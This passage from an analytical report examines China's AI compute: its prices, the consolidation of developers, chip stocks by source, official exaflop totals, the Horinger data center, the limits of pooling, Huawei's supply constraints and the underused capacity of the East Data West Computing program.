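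Other prices rose over the same year. In March, Alibaba announced increases of 5 to 34 percent for AI computing, and Tencent raised the prices of two models by more than 400 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). By August, Moonshot was charging over 3.5 times as much for output from Kimi K3 as from its predecessor, and DeepSeek had announced a large increase, while OpenAI and Google were cutting prices, according to Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026). The average price of a Chinese model nearly doubled from 2025 to 2026, according to a CAICT report cited in Dobler's *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr* (2026).

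According to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a company short of compute might raise prices to ration its chips and protect profits, or lower them to win customers and market share. Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes how some developers now also charge different rates at peak and off-peak hours. Prices thus partly replace a planner in allocating scarce compute. They direct it to those who will pay most, who may not be the developers best placed to build a leading model.

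They can also drive companies out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Wire China that some might leave the market if they couldn't keep up with DeepSeek's costs. Graylin and colleagues report that the exhibition at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026, and they judge that consolidation is well advanced. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* mentions that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years, though few can have been training large models. Rich newcomers can enter the field, but weaker companies are leaving, so it could support several leading developers for some time but not dozens.

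### How a shortage can keep developers separate

A shortage gives every developer a reason to find methods that need less compute. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek refined. It divides a very large model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot says it raised computing efficiency by 250 percent for Kimi K3. In December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, reported a 55-fold gain for his company's M4 model in two months, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. Each company chose its own starting point, so the two gains aren't comparable.

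Efficient methods reduce *N*, the compute that a leading training run needs. If China has enough compute for two such runs and developers learn to do the same work with a third of the compute, it has enough for six. But American developers can use the same methods with more chips, which raises the standard for a leading model. Efficiency therefore lets more Chinese companies reach a given level of capability, but perhaps not the frontier.

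The shortage also gives developers more reason to release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so a developer with few chips can gain users it could not serve itself. It can still earn money by hosting the model or adapting it for customers. Sun considers DeepSeek's releases a commercial bet of this kind that also suits the state. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and he concludes that their openness is mainly a business decision.

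Open release weakens one of the arguments for a merger, that separate companies waste compute by duplicating each other's work. In *AI 2027*, Chinese developers share research insights, data and compute because the government is nationalizing their work. In reality, many already publish their model weights, so competitors can study or build on them instead of starting from nothing. BOE, a display panel maker, built its factory model on open Chinese models. But developers publish weights only after training, so open release doesn't stop five companies from doing similar training runs at the same time, and it doesn't combine their chips.

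*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tests whether American policy contributed to this openness. They counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied projects related to language models in the weeks around four US measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After the measures, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. Chinese research output also grew relative to American output on topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

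The results fit the idea that scarcity encourages openness, but they are weak evidence that the controls caused it. Jin and colleagues used the time of day to infer where programmers were, and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China. GitHub records events in universal time, so those hours include the European working day and part of the American one. The window around the December 2024 controls also includes the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have drawn attention to Chinese models anyway. The comparison of research topics uses paper counts, which rise when Chinese AI research as a whole grows. Copying software is also different from a company's decision to publish a model it paid to train.

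Chinese developers may not keep releasing their models openly. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes developers introducing new commercial licenses as they look for better returns. If the best models became closed or expensive to build on, weaker developers would lose a cheap way to catch up.

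### The scale at which competition would end

China can sustain competition among leading developers only while a single company can obtain enough chips to train a leading model. The earlier example with five equal developers omits part of the problem, because real companies differ in size. Suppose instead that five companies can use 150,000, 80,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents for training, or 300,000 in all.

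| Chips needed for a leading run | Who could train the model |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Three companies, each on its own |
| 100,000 | Only the largest company |
| 200,000 | No single company, but a pool of several |
| 400,000 | Nobody in the country |

In this example, competition ends when a leading run needs more than 80,000 chips, the most the second-largest company can supply. Companies would need to pool their chips only if a run required more than 150,000. Between 80,000 and 150,000, China would have one private company at the frontier and no national project. Scarcity can therefore end competition well before Beijing has a reason to merge companies.

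ByteDance's budget allows a rough estimate of the largest training run a private Chinese developer could carry out alone. Huxiu puts the company's capital spending for 2026 at up to $70 billion. If half of this goes on accelerators, at $40,000 per H100-equivalent including servers and networking, ByteDance could pay for 875,000. If it could link a third of them for one training run, its limit would be about 290,000. But if the chip shortage let it obtain only a quarter of the chips it could pay for, the limit would fall to about 73,000. On these assumptions, even the richest private developer could no longer train a leading model alone once a run needed somewhere between 70,000 and 290,000 H100-equivalents. Competition would end sooner, once only one company could still obtain and link enough chips.

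Leading Chinese runs seem to be well below that. Triolo expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia hardware if it can get thousands of Blackwells, the chip generation after the H100. If such a run takes the equivalent of 10,000 H100s today, and leading runs and ByteDance's limit grow at the rates used earlier for training runs and the chip stock, leading runs would outgrow the lower limit after about three years and the upper one after about five.

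That leaves time for competition only if China's leaders accept models somewhat behind the American ones. If a Chinese developer had to match xAI's 100,000-chip runs of 2025, the lower limit would already be too small. The two views of China's future therefore depend partly on what counts as keeping up, since the chips that can support several developers a few months behind would not be enough for one serious attempt to lead.

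The American rule of November 2026 could end competition sooner. Graylin reports that developers still train China's leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips they use through partners abroad, and the rule restricts that kind of access. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* adds that American AI companies are clamping down on other methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Independent start-ups would probably suffer first, because they have less money than ByteDance or Alibaba to buy domestic chips and no large cloud business.

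There were signs of strain by the end of the year. Yan gave MiniMax's M4 a score of 50 out of 100, citing limited computing power as the main reason. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began limiting conversations in its app and on its website on 15 November. It also reports that new models are arriving more slowly and that several developers are turning to application suites and to the software that lets models carry out tasks. A company can compete in those products with a model that someone else trained. China could therefore keep dozens of AI companies while the number that train leading models falls to two or three, which would be much easier for Beijing to merge.

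## How much advanced compute China has, who holds it and why it is short

By the autumn of 2026, data centers in China held AI chips with the combined speed of roughly 2.6 million Nvidia H100s, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100-equivalents abroad. The first number comes from an official total and the second from a simulation, so either could be far off. They are still good enough to judge roughly whether China could match a leading American developer by pooling its chips.

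### Where the chips come from

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, gives the most detailed count by source. It adds up the chips that had reached China by about the end of 2025 and those that Chinese companies could use remotely in other countries.

| Source | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
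| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best documented because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Nearly 1.5 million of the legally imported chips are H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may beat the H100 at inference. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China can serve.

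Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central estimate is 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives a central estimate of 700,000. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. A single new case can still change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of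 a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell Nvidia chips to China.

Zakaria's count of Chinese-made chips is already out of date. Huawei supplies more than three quarters of these chips' total computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's sales of the Ascend 910C at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, compared with 650,000 in Zakaria's count. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The 910C has about three quarters of the H100's speed and the new Ascend 950 about half, so the year's output should come to between 750,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as all Chinese chipmakers combined had supplied before.

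Rented compute is the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria's simulation combined known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with ranges for data centers elsewhere and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is nearly half of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and it is that high mostly because cloud companies disclose little about their customers.

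ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand, by working out how much compute China's AI industry needs for its workloads, and again got about 2.8 million. Nick Corvino, who made that estimate, says it involved even more guesswork than the chip count, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

### Reading the official totals

Chinese officials publish a national total for AI compute in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. A chip does more operations per second when it works with shorter numbers, so a total in exaflops means little without the number format. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

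| End of | Agency | Official total, exaflops | H100-equivalents if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | 2.5 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

*报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the December total, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) the June total, and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) the July total. All three specify 16-bit numbers. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives the September total without stating the number format.

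Zakaria's count supports the view that officials used 16-bit ratings. Zakaria estimates that the chips inside China at the end of 2025 equaled about 1.8 million H100s, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones, whose owners have reason not to report them. The official figure of 1.6 million is between the two. If officials had used 8-bit ratings, their total would equal only 800,000 H100s, far fewer than China had bought legally or made itself.

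The September figure fits too. Three quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add roughly 560,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents to Zakaria's 1.8 million, giving 2.4 to 2.7 million before counting other suppliers. But some of those chips would not yet have been installed. The two agencies may also count slightly different things. Together, their figures imply growth of 12 percent in July but only 6 percent over the next two months.

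Mixing number formats can cause large errors. In his CSIS paper, Harithas compared an official Chinese target with American chips rated at 4 petaflops each. Even Nvidia's B200 reaches only 2.25 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, so that rating must assume a less demanding calculation. Dividing China's June total by 4 petaflops would give about 550,000 chips instead of 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's advertised figures need the same care. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes clusters of 15,488 chips that scale to 120 exaflops. This cannot be a 16-bit figure, because it works out at 7.7 petaflops per chip, about ten times the 16-bit speed of a 910C. Reading it as one would put almost 5 percent of the national total in a single cluster.

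All these totals also use manufacturers' stated speeds, which chips rarely reach in practice. On paper, a 910C has 76 percent of an H100's speed. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that it reached about 60 percent in DeepSeek's tests, and that Huawei's software crashes often and is poorly documented. Nvidia won't service smuggled Nvidia chips if a large cluster breaks down.

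### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity from satellite images by counting the cooling units on and around the buildings, since a building's cooling limits how much power its chips can use. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, and together they could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four were in operation, based on colored traces on the cooling fans that suggested they were turning.

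They then estimated which chips were inside by assuming that each building contained the Huawei chips on sale about four months before it opened, and that about 76 percent of the racks held equipment, the reported rate for the area. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026, and projects 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, already has about 14 times Horinger's present capacity. Its roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents equal 43 percent of China's official total for September 2026.

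Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites, Huawei's campus at Wuhu and a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that Ulanqab has 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly owned and used by ByteDance, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. If Wuhu is as large as Ulanqab, the three sites together have about an eighth of China's official total.

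This list could be missing a hidden cluster of the kind Harithas imagines, but such a cluster would need many chips, and Horinger alone had taken about 11 percent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. A secret site with a million H100-equivalents would need about 1.3 million 910Cs, more than Huawei had sold by March 2026. Anyone who compared Huawei's sales with the chips in known data centers would notice it, unless it ran mainly on smuggled hardware.

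### Who holds the chips

It is easier to say where China's chips are than who owns them. The National Data Administration said in August 2026 that the eight national hubs and three zones that coordinate computing with power supply had more than 85 percent of the country's AI compute. Inner Mongolia alone had 277 exaflops in May, about 17 percent of the national total, according to Trivium China (2026). These areas are large and contain many separate data centers. At the end of 2025, the country had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 accelerators each. If each had only 10,000, all 42 together would have held less than a tenth of China's chips.

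Private companies, state telecom companies and local governments all own chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for Nvidia's H20s. Alibaba also makes its own accelerators and had sold 470,000 by Zakaria's estimate, and Baidu's chip unit had sold 200,000. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger. The state telecom companies and local governments have their own data centers, but the national totals don't separate their chips from those of private companies.

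Independent laboratories own less compute but are starting to build capacity. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, if Huawei can make them in time. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal Horinger's current capacity. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

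The compute rented abroad is probably spread across fewer companies, since Zakaria's list of known projects consists largely of clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. It includes some of the best chips Chinese companies can use, but it would be the hardest for Beijing to pool. Officials can pressure ByteDance, but they can't order a data center in Malaysia to join a national cluster, and the data center's owner or the American government could cut off access.

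Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated among American companies, even without a national project. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to other developers, so the figure measures ownership, not control of a single effort. Still, China's supply is smaller than America's and probably more scattered.

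### Could China match an American developer by pooling?

The sum behind the case for pooling is simple. If an American developer has a share *a* of American compute *U*, and China has *C*, then China must pool the fraction

*p* = *a* × *U* / *C*

of its own compute to match that developer. When *p* is above 1, even complete pooling falls short.

Harithas projects 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones. A laboratory with 20 percent of the American stock would have about 2.9 million chips. If all chips were equally fast, China could match that laboratory by pooling 62 percent of its own stock. If Chinese chips average half the speed of American ones, however, China's total is equivalent to only 2.3 million American chips, and pooling all of them would not be enough.

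Half an H100's speed now looks like a generous estimate for the average accelerator in China. Zakaria's figures imply that China had about 4.8 million accelerators at the end of 2025, very close to Harithas's projection. Together, these chips had the speed of only 1.8 million H100s, so the average chip had 38 percent of an H100's speed.

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. These shares measure computing power rather than the number of chips. A developer with 20 percent of the American share would have 14.4 percent of the world's compute, about 1.4 times as much as all of China.

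| American rival | Share of the compute in China needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 20% of US chips, Harithas's projections, equal speed | 62% |
| The same, with Chinese chips half as fast | 124% |
| 20% of US compute, Epoch AI's shares | 144% |
| 10% of US compute, Epoch AI's shares | 72% |
| Colossus 2 alone, autumn 2026 | 43% |
| xAI at the end of 2025 | About 30% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that xAI had about 3 percent of the world's compute. On that estimate, China could have matched xAI and had enough compute left for two more projects of the same size, so the comparison depends heavily on which rival is chosen.

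Renting chips abroad would help only slightly. A million rented H100-equivalents would add about 5 percentage points to China's share of world compute. The project would then need 96 percent of China's owned and rented compute, down from 144 percent without the rented chips, and almost none would be left to serve the public.

A single project would therefore make the difference in matching a rival only within a narrow range, which Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of compute put at 7 to 14 percent of the American stock. Matching a rival with 7 percent would take half of China's compute, and matching one with 14 percent would take all of it. If half of China's chips had to keep running existing services, the range would fall to between 3.5 and 7 percent.

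The leading American developer may well be above that range, or soon will be. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is nearly as much as China's official total for June. Pooling would still give China a larger project than it could have otherwise, but it probably wouldn't be enough to match the Americans in compute.

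### Why Chinese models lag less than Chinese chips

China has stayed close to the US in AI models without equal compute. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years in performance, and Somala and Bye expect that gap to last until 2030. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

The national average understates the quality of the chips used to train China's leading models, partly because Chinese developers have mostly trained on Nvidia hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training, and DeepSeek's plans for its Inner Mongolia site suggest the same approach.

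Another reason is that a chip shortage limits services and experiments well before it prevents Chinese companies from building good models, which is consistent with RAND's factory comparison. The longer Chinese models stay only a few months behind, the less reason Beijing has to disrupt its companies for a larger training run.

The lag could grow if developers lose their foreign chips. A Chinese company that had to train on Huawei's Ascend chips would face slower hardware and worse software. Even Huawei's publicly known training runs had used only several thousand chips by mid-2025.

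### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap soon

Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply. Huawei's output is limited partly by its manufacturing partner, SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that fewer than half of the advanced chips SMIC made in 2025 were usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

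Huawei also used to get processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan, through companies acting on its behalf. TSMC made over 2 million of them for the Ascend 910B, according to estimates in the same article, and stopped supplying the firm involved when its link to Huawei became known. A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two, so the chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 needed about 2.4 million. Much of the "Chinese-made" compute in Zakaria's count may therefore use dies made in Taiwan.

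High-bandwidth memory is now the tightest limit on China's advanced compute. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's total computing power if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically, it would still have only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

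Local governments are planning for far more chips than these forecasts allow. In Inner Mongolia, projects in operation account for only 7.46 percent of planned investment in computing, and Trivium China thinks the plan probably does not rely on Nvidia chips. If Trivium is right, Beijing is counting on domestic production to grow much faster than Epoch AI expects. If production grows more slowly, many of the new data centers will be built before there are chips for them.

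### How much of the shortage Beijing chose

The US government is responsible for the largest part of the shortage, but the Chinese government has also turned away chips that the US was willing to allow.

China first restricted chip imports itself with the H20, when the United States allowed sales again in the summer of 2025. The loss in computing speed was modest. Between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025, Chinese customers had bought H20s equivalent to 224,000 H100s. Buying that many again would have added less than a tenth to the computing speed China had in September 2026, though it would have helped more with inference.

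H200 sales could have made a much larger difference. In arguing against them, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million would have more than doubled China's stock of compute. A less extreme 500,000 would have added about a fifth. Nobody knows how many H200s Chinese companies would have bought under the American quantity limit and fee.

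By March 2026, Nvidia had American licenses and Chinese orders for its H200 chips, but deliveries stalled, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese import rules might be the reason. According to the site, American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad. A company that followed both rules had nowhere to install an H200 unless Beijing made an exception, as it later did for ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia told investors that it was effectively shut out of China's data center market and expected no revenue from it.

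While Huawei can sell everything it makes, requiring state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips adds little to the supply of Huawei's Ascend chips in the short run. The rule mainly changes who gets them, directing to state-backed sites chips that private developers might otherwise have bought. It may raise supply later by assuring chipmakers of customers. Epoch AI found that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new compute in China, at least by rated speed, but attributed the change to the pause in Nvidia's exports.

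Beijing accepted a worse shortage now in the hope of depending less on American chips later. It may also have expected Washington to change its policy again, which would have made a cluster built on H200s hard to expand or repair. These choices are hard to reconcile with a rush to build one project that could match the Americans, because a government in a rush would presumably take every H200 on offer and put them in one place.

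Beijing's rule has also encouraged companies to put their best chips abroad, where they are hardest to pool and most exposed to American policy. The American restrictions of November 2026 target this overseas compute. If Chinese companies lost all of it, the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in Zakaria's count would fall to about 1.8 million, a far larger loss than the one caused by Beijing's refusal of the H20. Beijing could replace part of that loss by letting in more H200s, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them.

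## East Data West Computing and the underused data centers

While Chinese developers ran short of good AI chips, local governments and investors built hundreds of AI data centers that have struggled to find customers. Many are in places favored by East Data West Computing, Beijing's longest-running attempt to decide where China's compute goes. The program's results bear on whether Beijing could gather that compute into one project.

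### A program older than the chip controls

The program began with Guizhou, a poor province looking for a new industry. *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces it to 2011, when Li Zhanshu, a senior official there who later became Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed a development zone called Gui'an. The central government approved the zone in 2014. Guizhou offered cool weather, hydropower and tax exemptions, and Tencent, Huawei, Apple and the three state telecom companies put data centers there.

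*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that the program first appeared in an NDRC document in March 2020 and that a pilot began in Gansu province that September. In May 2021 the NDRC and three other agencies issued an implementation plan. On 17 February 2022 Beijing ordered work to begin on eight hubs and ten "data center clusters" within them. These clusters are zones for many separate buildings, not the linked chips that a training run needs.

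| Hub | Data center zones | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Northwest of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Region around Shanghai |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Inland Guangdong |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | The two largest western cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Southwest |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Northern grassland |
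| Gansu | Qingyang | Northwest |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Northwest |

Officials wanted to save energy and develop poorer regions. At the end of 2021 the eastern provinces had nearly 80 percent of China's 4.15 million data center racks but were running short of land and power, according to Sixth Tone's *Five Things to Know About China’s Mega East-West Data Center Plan* (2022). The West had wind, sunshine and cold air, and officials hoped data centers would bring it new industries such as data labeling. Under the 2021 plan, the four remote hubs would handle work that could wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage. Training large AI models, which also tolerates delay, became an important use only later.

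All of this planning came before the chip controls of October 2022. The controls might explain the program's later growth, but so might energy policy. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that the energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as electricity demand that planners should connect directly to wind and solar farms. The largest groups of data centers are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where the grid often cannot absorb all the renewable power. Beijing would have this reason to build there even without the chip controls.

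The government's own spending was fairly small. By August 2024 it had invested about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion), and total investment, including money from companies, had passed 200 billion yuan ($27 billion). Stokols estimates from disclosed projects that the ten zones had about 240 billion yuan in investment by the end of that year. The state's direct contribution over two and a half years was less than a tenth of the $70 billion that ByteDance alone may spend in 2026.

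Beijing modeled the program on earlier projects that moved water from south to north and electricity from west to east. For electricity, the central government made eastern provinces buy western power regardless of local prices, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*. The data center program, by contrast, doesn't require customers to rent computing capacity in western hubs such as Ningxia. Companies may build outside the hubs, although they lose local incentives if they do. Customers also care which chips a data center has, what software the chips run and who repairs them, concerns that don't arise when they buy electricity.

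### How far west the computers went

Irene and Nick argue in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article, that the program has moved much less data center capacity west than its name suggests. They cite the think tank CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces by data center capacity. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu, and the only western entries in the top ten are Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Three of the program's eight hubs cover the hinterlands of rich eastern cities, and a fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, which have more than 50 million people between them. Irene and Nick think most new capacity has gone to the outskirts of eastern cities.

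Some analysts think officials overestimated the value of cheap electricity. The NDRC justified the program by saying power can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But chips and construction cost far more than operations, and Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the West and as high as 0.43 yuan in the East. That saving would lower the three-year cost by about 3 percent. A remote site can easily lose as much through repairs and delays, because about seven eighths of China's data center specialists work in the north, east and south.

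A reader of ChinaTalk objected that "east" and "west" are partly economic labels in Chinese policy. On this view, the policy aims to move work that tolerates delay out of crowded cities to wherever land and energy are cheaper. Official statements support that reading. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV summed up the policy as urgent jobs in the east and slow jobs in the west. Its examples included data sent 2,000 kilometers from Chongqing to Xinjiang, where developers train models using wind and solar power. By this standard, a data center an hour outside Beijing could also count as a success. However, the goal is so loose that it is hard to say what would count as failure.

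*让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), an article by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares each region's share of AI compute with its estimated share of demand.

| Region | Share of AI compute, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

Irene and Nick are right that the East still has most of the capacity, but the western regions now hold a third of the country's AI compute. In 2022, the East had about 80 percent of China's compute. That figure covered all kinds of computing, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real shift, so "fake" is too strong a word for the program. The West now has about three times as much AI compute as its own customers are likely to need, and the excess must either serve the East or stand idle.

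Distance prevents less of this trade than critics suggest. 郭 reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, far too long for self-driving cars, which need a response within a few milliseconds. But a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer, so its user would hardly notice another tenth of a second. The delay matters even less for a training run whose chips are all in one place. In 2024 a data center executive told Stokols that his firm had opened a subsidiary in a remote hub, where Stokols thinks it was probably training models on restricted Nvidia chips.

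### How much capacity is idle

Reports of idle data centers use "utilization" for different measures, including rack occupancy (the share of racks that hold equipment) and chip load (the share of time that installed chips are working). Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's account of a center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city, where rack occupancy was under 50 percent and chip load under 30 percent. The center therefore did less than 15 percent of the work it could have done with full racks and busy chips. It still cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run.

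The newspaper counted nearly 150 AI data center projects in operation in late 2024 and nearly 400 more in construction or planning. Local media soon reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was idle, according to TechRadar. An earlier warning in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) concerned ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. In 2025 Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* cited a Reuters report that many centers were idle or running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reported that more than 500 AI data centers were in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 others were still in construction or planning. The two counts may rest on different definitions of a center, but the number in use clearly grew quickly while reports of idleness continued.

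| Period | Reported figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% nationally, 30–40% in the West | Data center utilization, type not stated | Sixth Tone |
| 2024 | Under 5% | Use of ordinary processors in privately held servers | The Star |
| Around the end of 2024 | Under 50% and under 30% | Rack occupancy and chip load at one western center | Irene and Nick |
| 2025 | 20–30% | Load at many underused data centers | Tom's Hardware |
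| 2025 | 36.8% | Hours of chip time used, as a share of hours supplied | 赛格大道 |
| 2026 | Under 30% | Average use of AI chips, adjusted for how fast they run | Huxiu |
| 2026 | About 76% | Rack occupancy reported for the Horinger area | Cottier and Bye |

The figures for the hubs tend to be higher partly because they count racks rather than chips. A center can fill three quarters of its racks while most of its chips sit idle, so the 76 percent at Horinger is consistent with a national chip figure of 30 percent. The government's 60 percent target in its 2021–2023 plan also applied to racks. 郭's comparison with North America, where only about 1 percent of data center space is vacant, does not show that American chips are used more, because the vacancy rate measures unrented space.

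The figure of under 30 percent also combines two problems. Huxiu reports that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud calculated it by multiplying how fully the chips are loaded, estimated at 0.5, by how efficiently they run, estimated at 0.6. Better software could recover some of the loss from inefficiency, but moving jobs between data centers would not. Headline claims that 70 percent of China's AI compute is idle therefore overstate how much another user could borrow.

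CAICT's 36.8 percent figure seems to cover only a small part of the country's chips. CAICT counted about 3.8 billion card-hours of supply in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, so 434,000 accelerators running for all 8,760 hours of the year would supply that total. China had about 4.8 million accelerators by the end of 2025. Many arrived during the year and some would have been out of service, but that could hardly explain an elevenfold difference.

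If the CAICT figure is right for the chips it covers, the unused 2.4 billion card-hours equal the full-time work of about 274,000 accelerators for a year. At the average speed of accelerators in China, that is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6 percent of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. The figure doesn't cover China's other accelerators, which may also have idle hours. But it doesn't support the idea that Beijing could nearly triple China's usable compute by filling the unused time.

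### Why idle centers and scarce chips coexist

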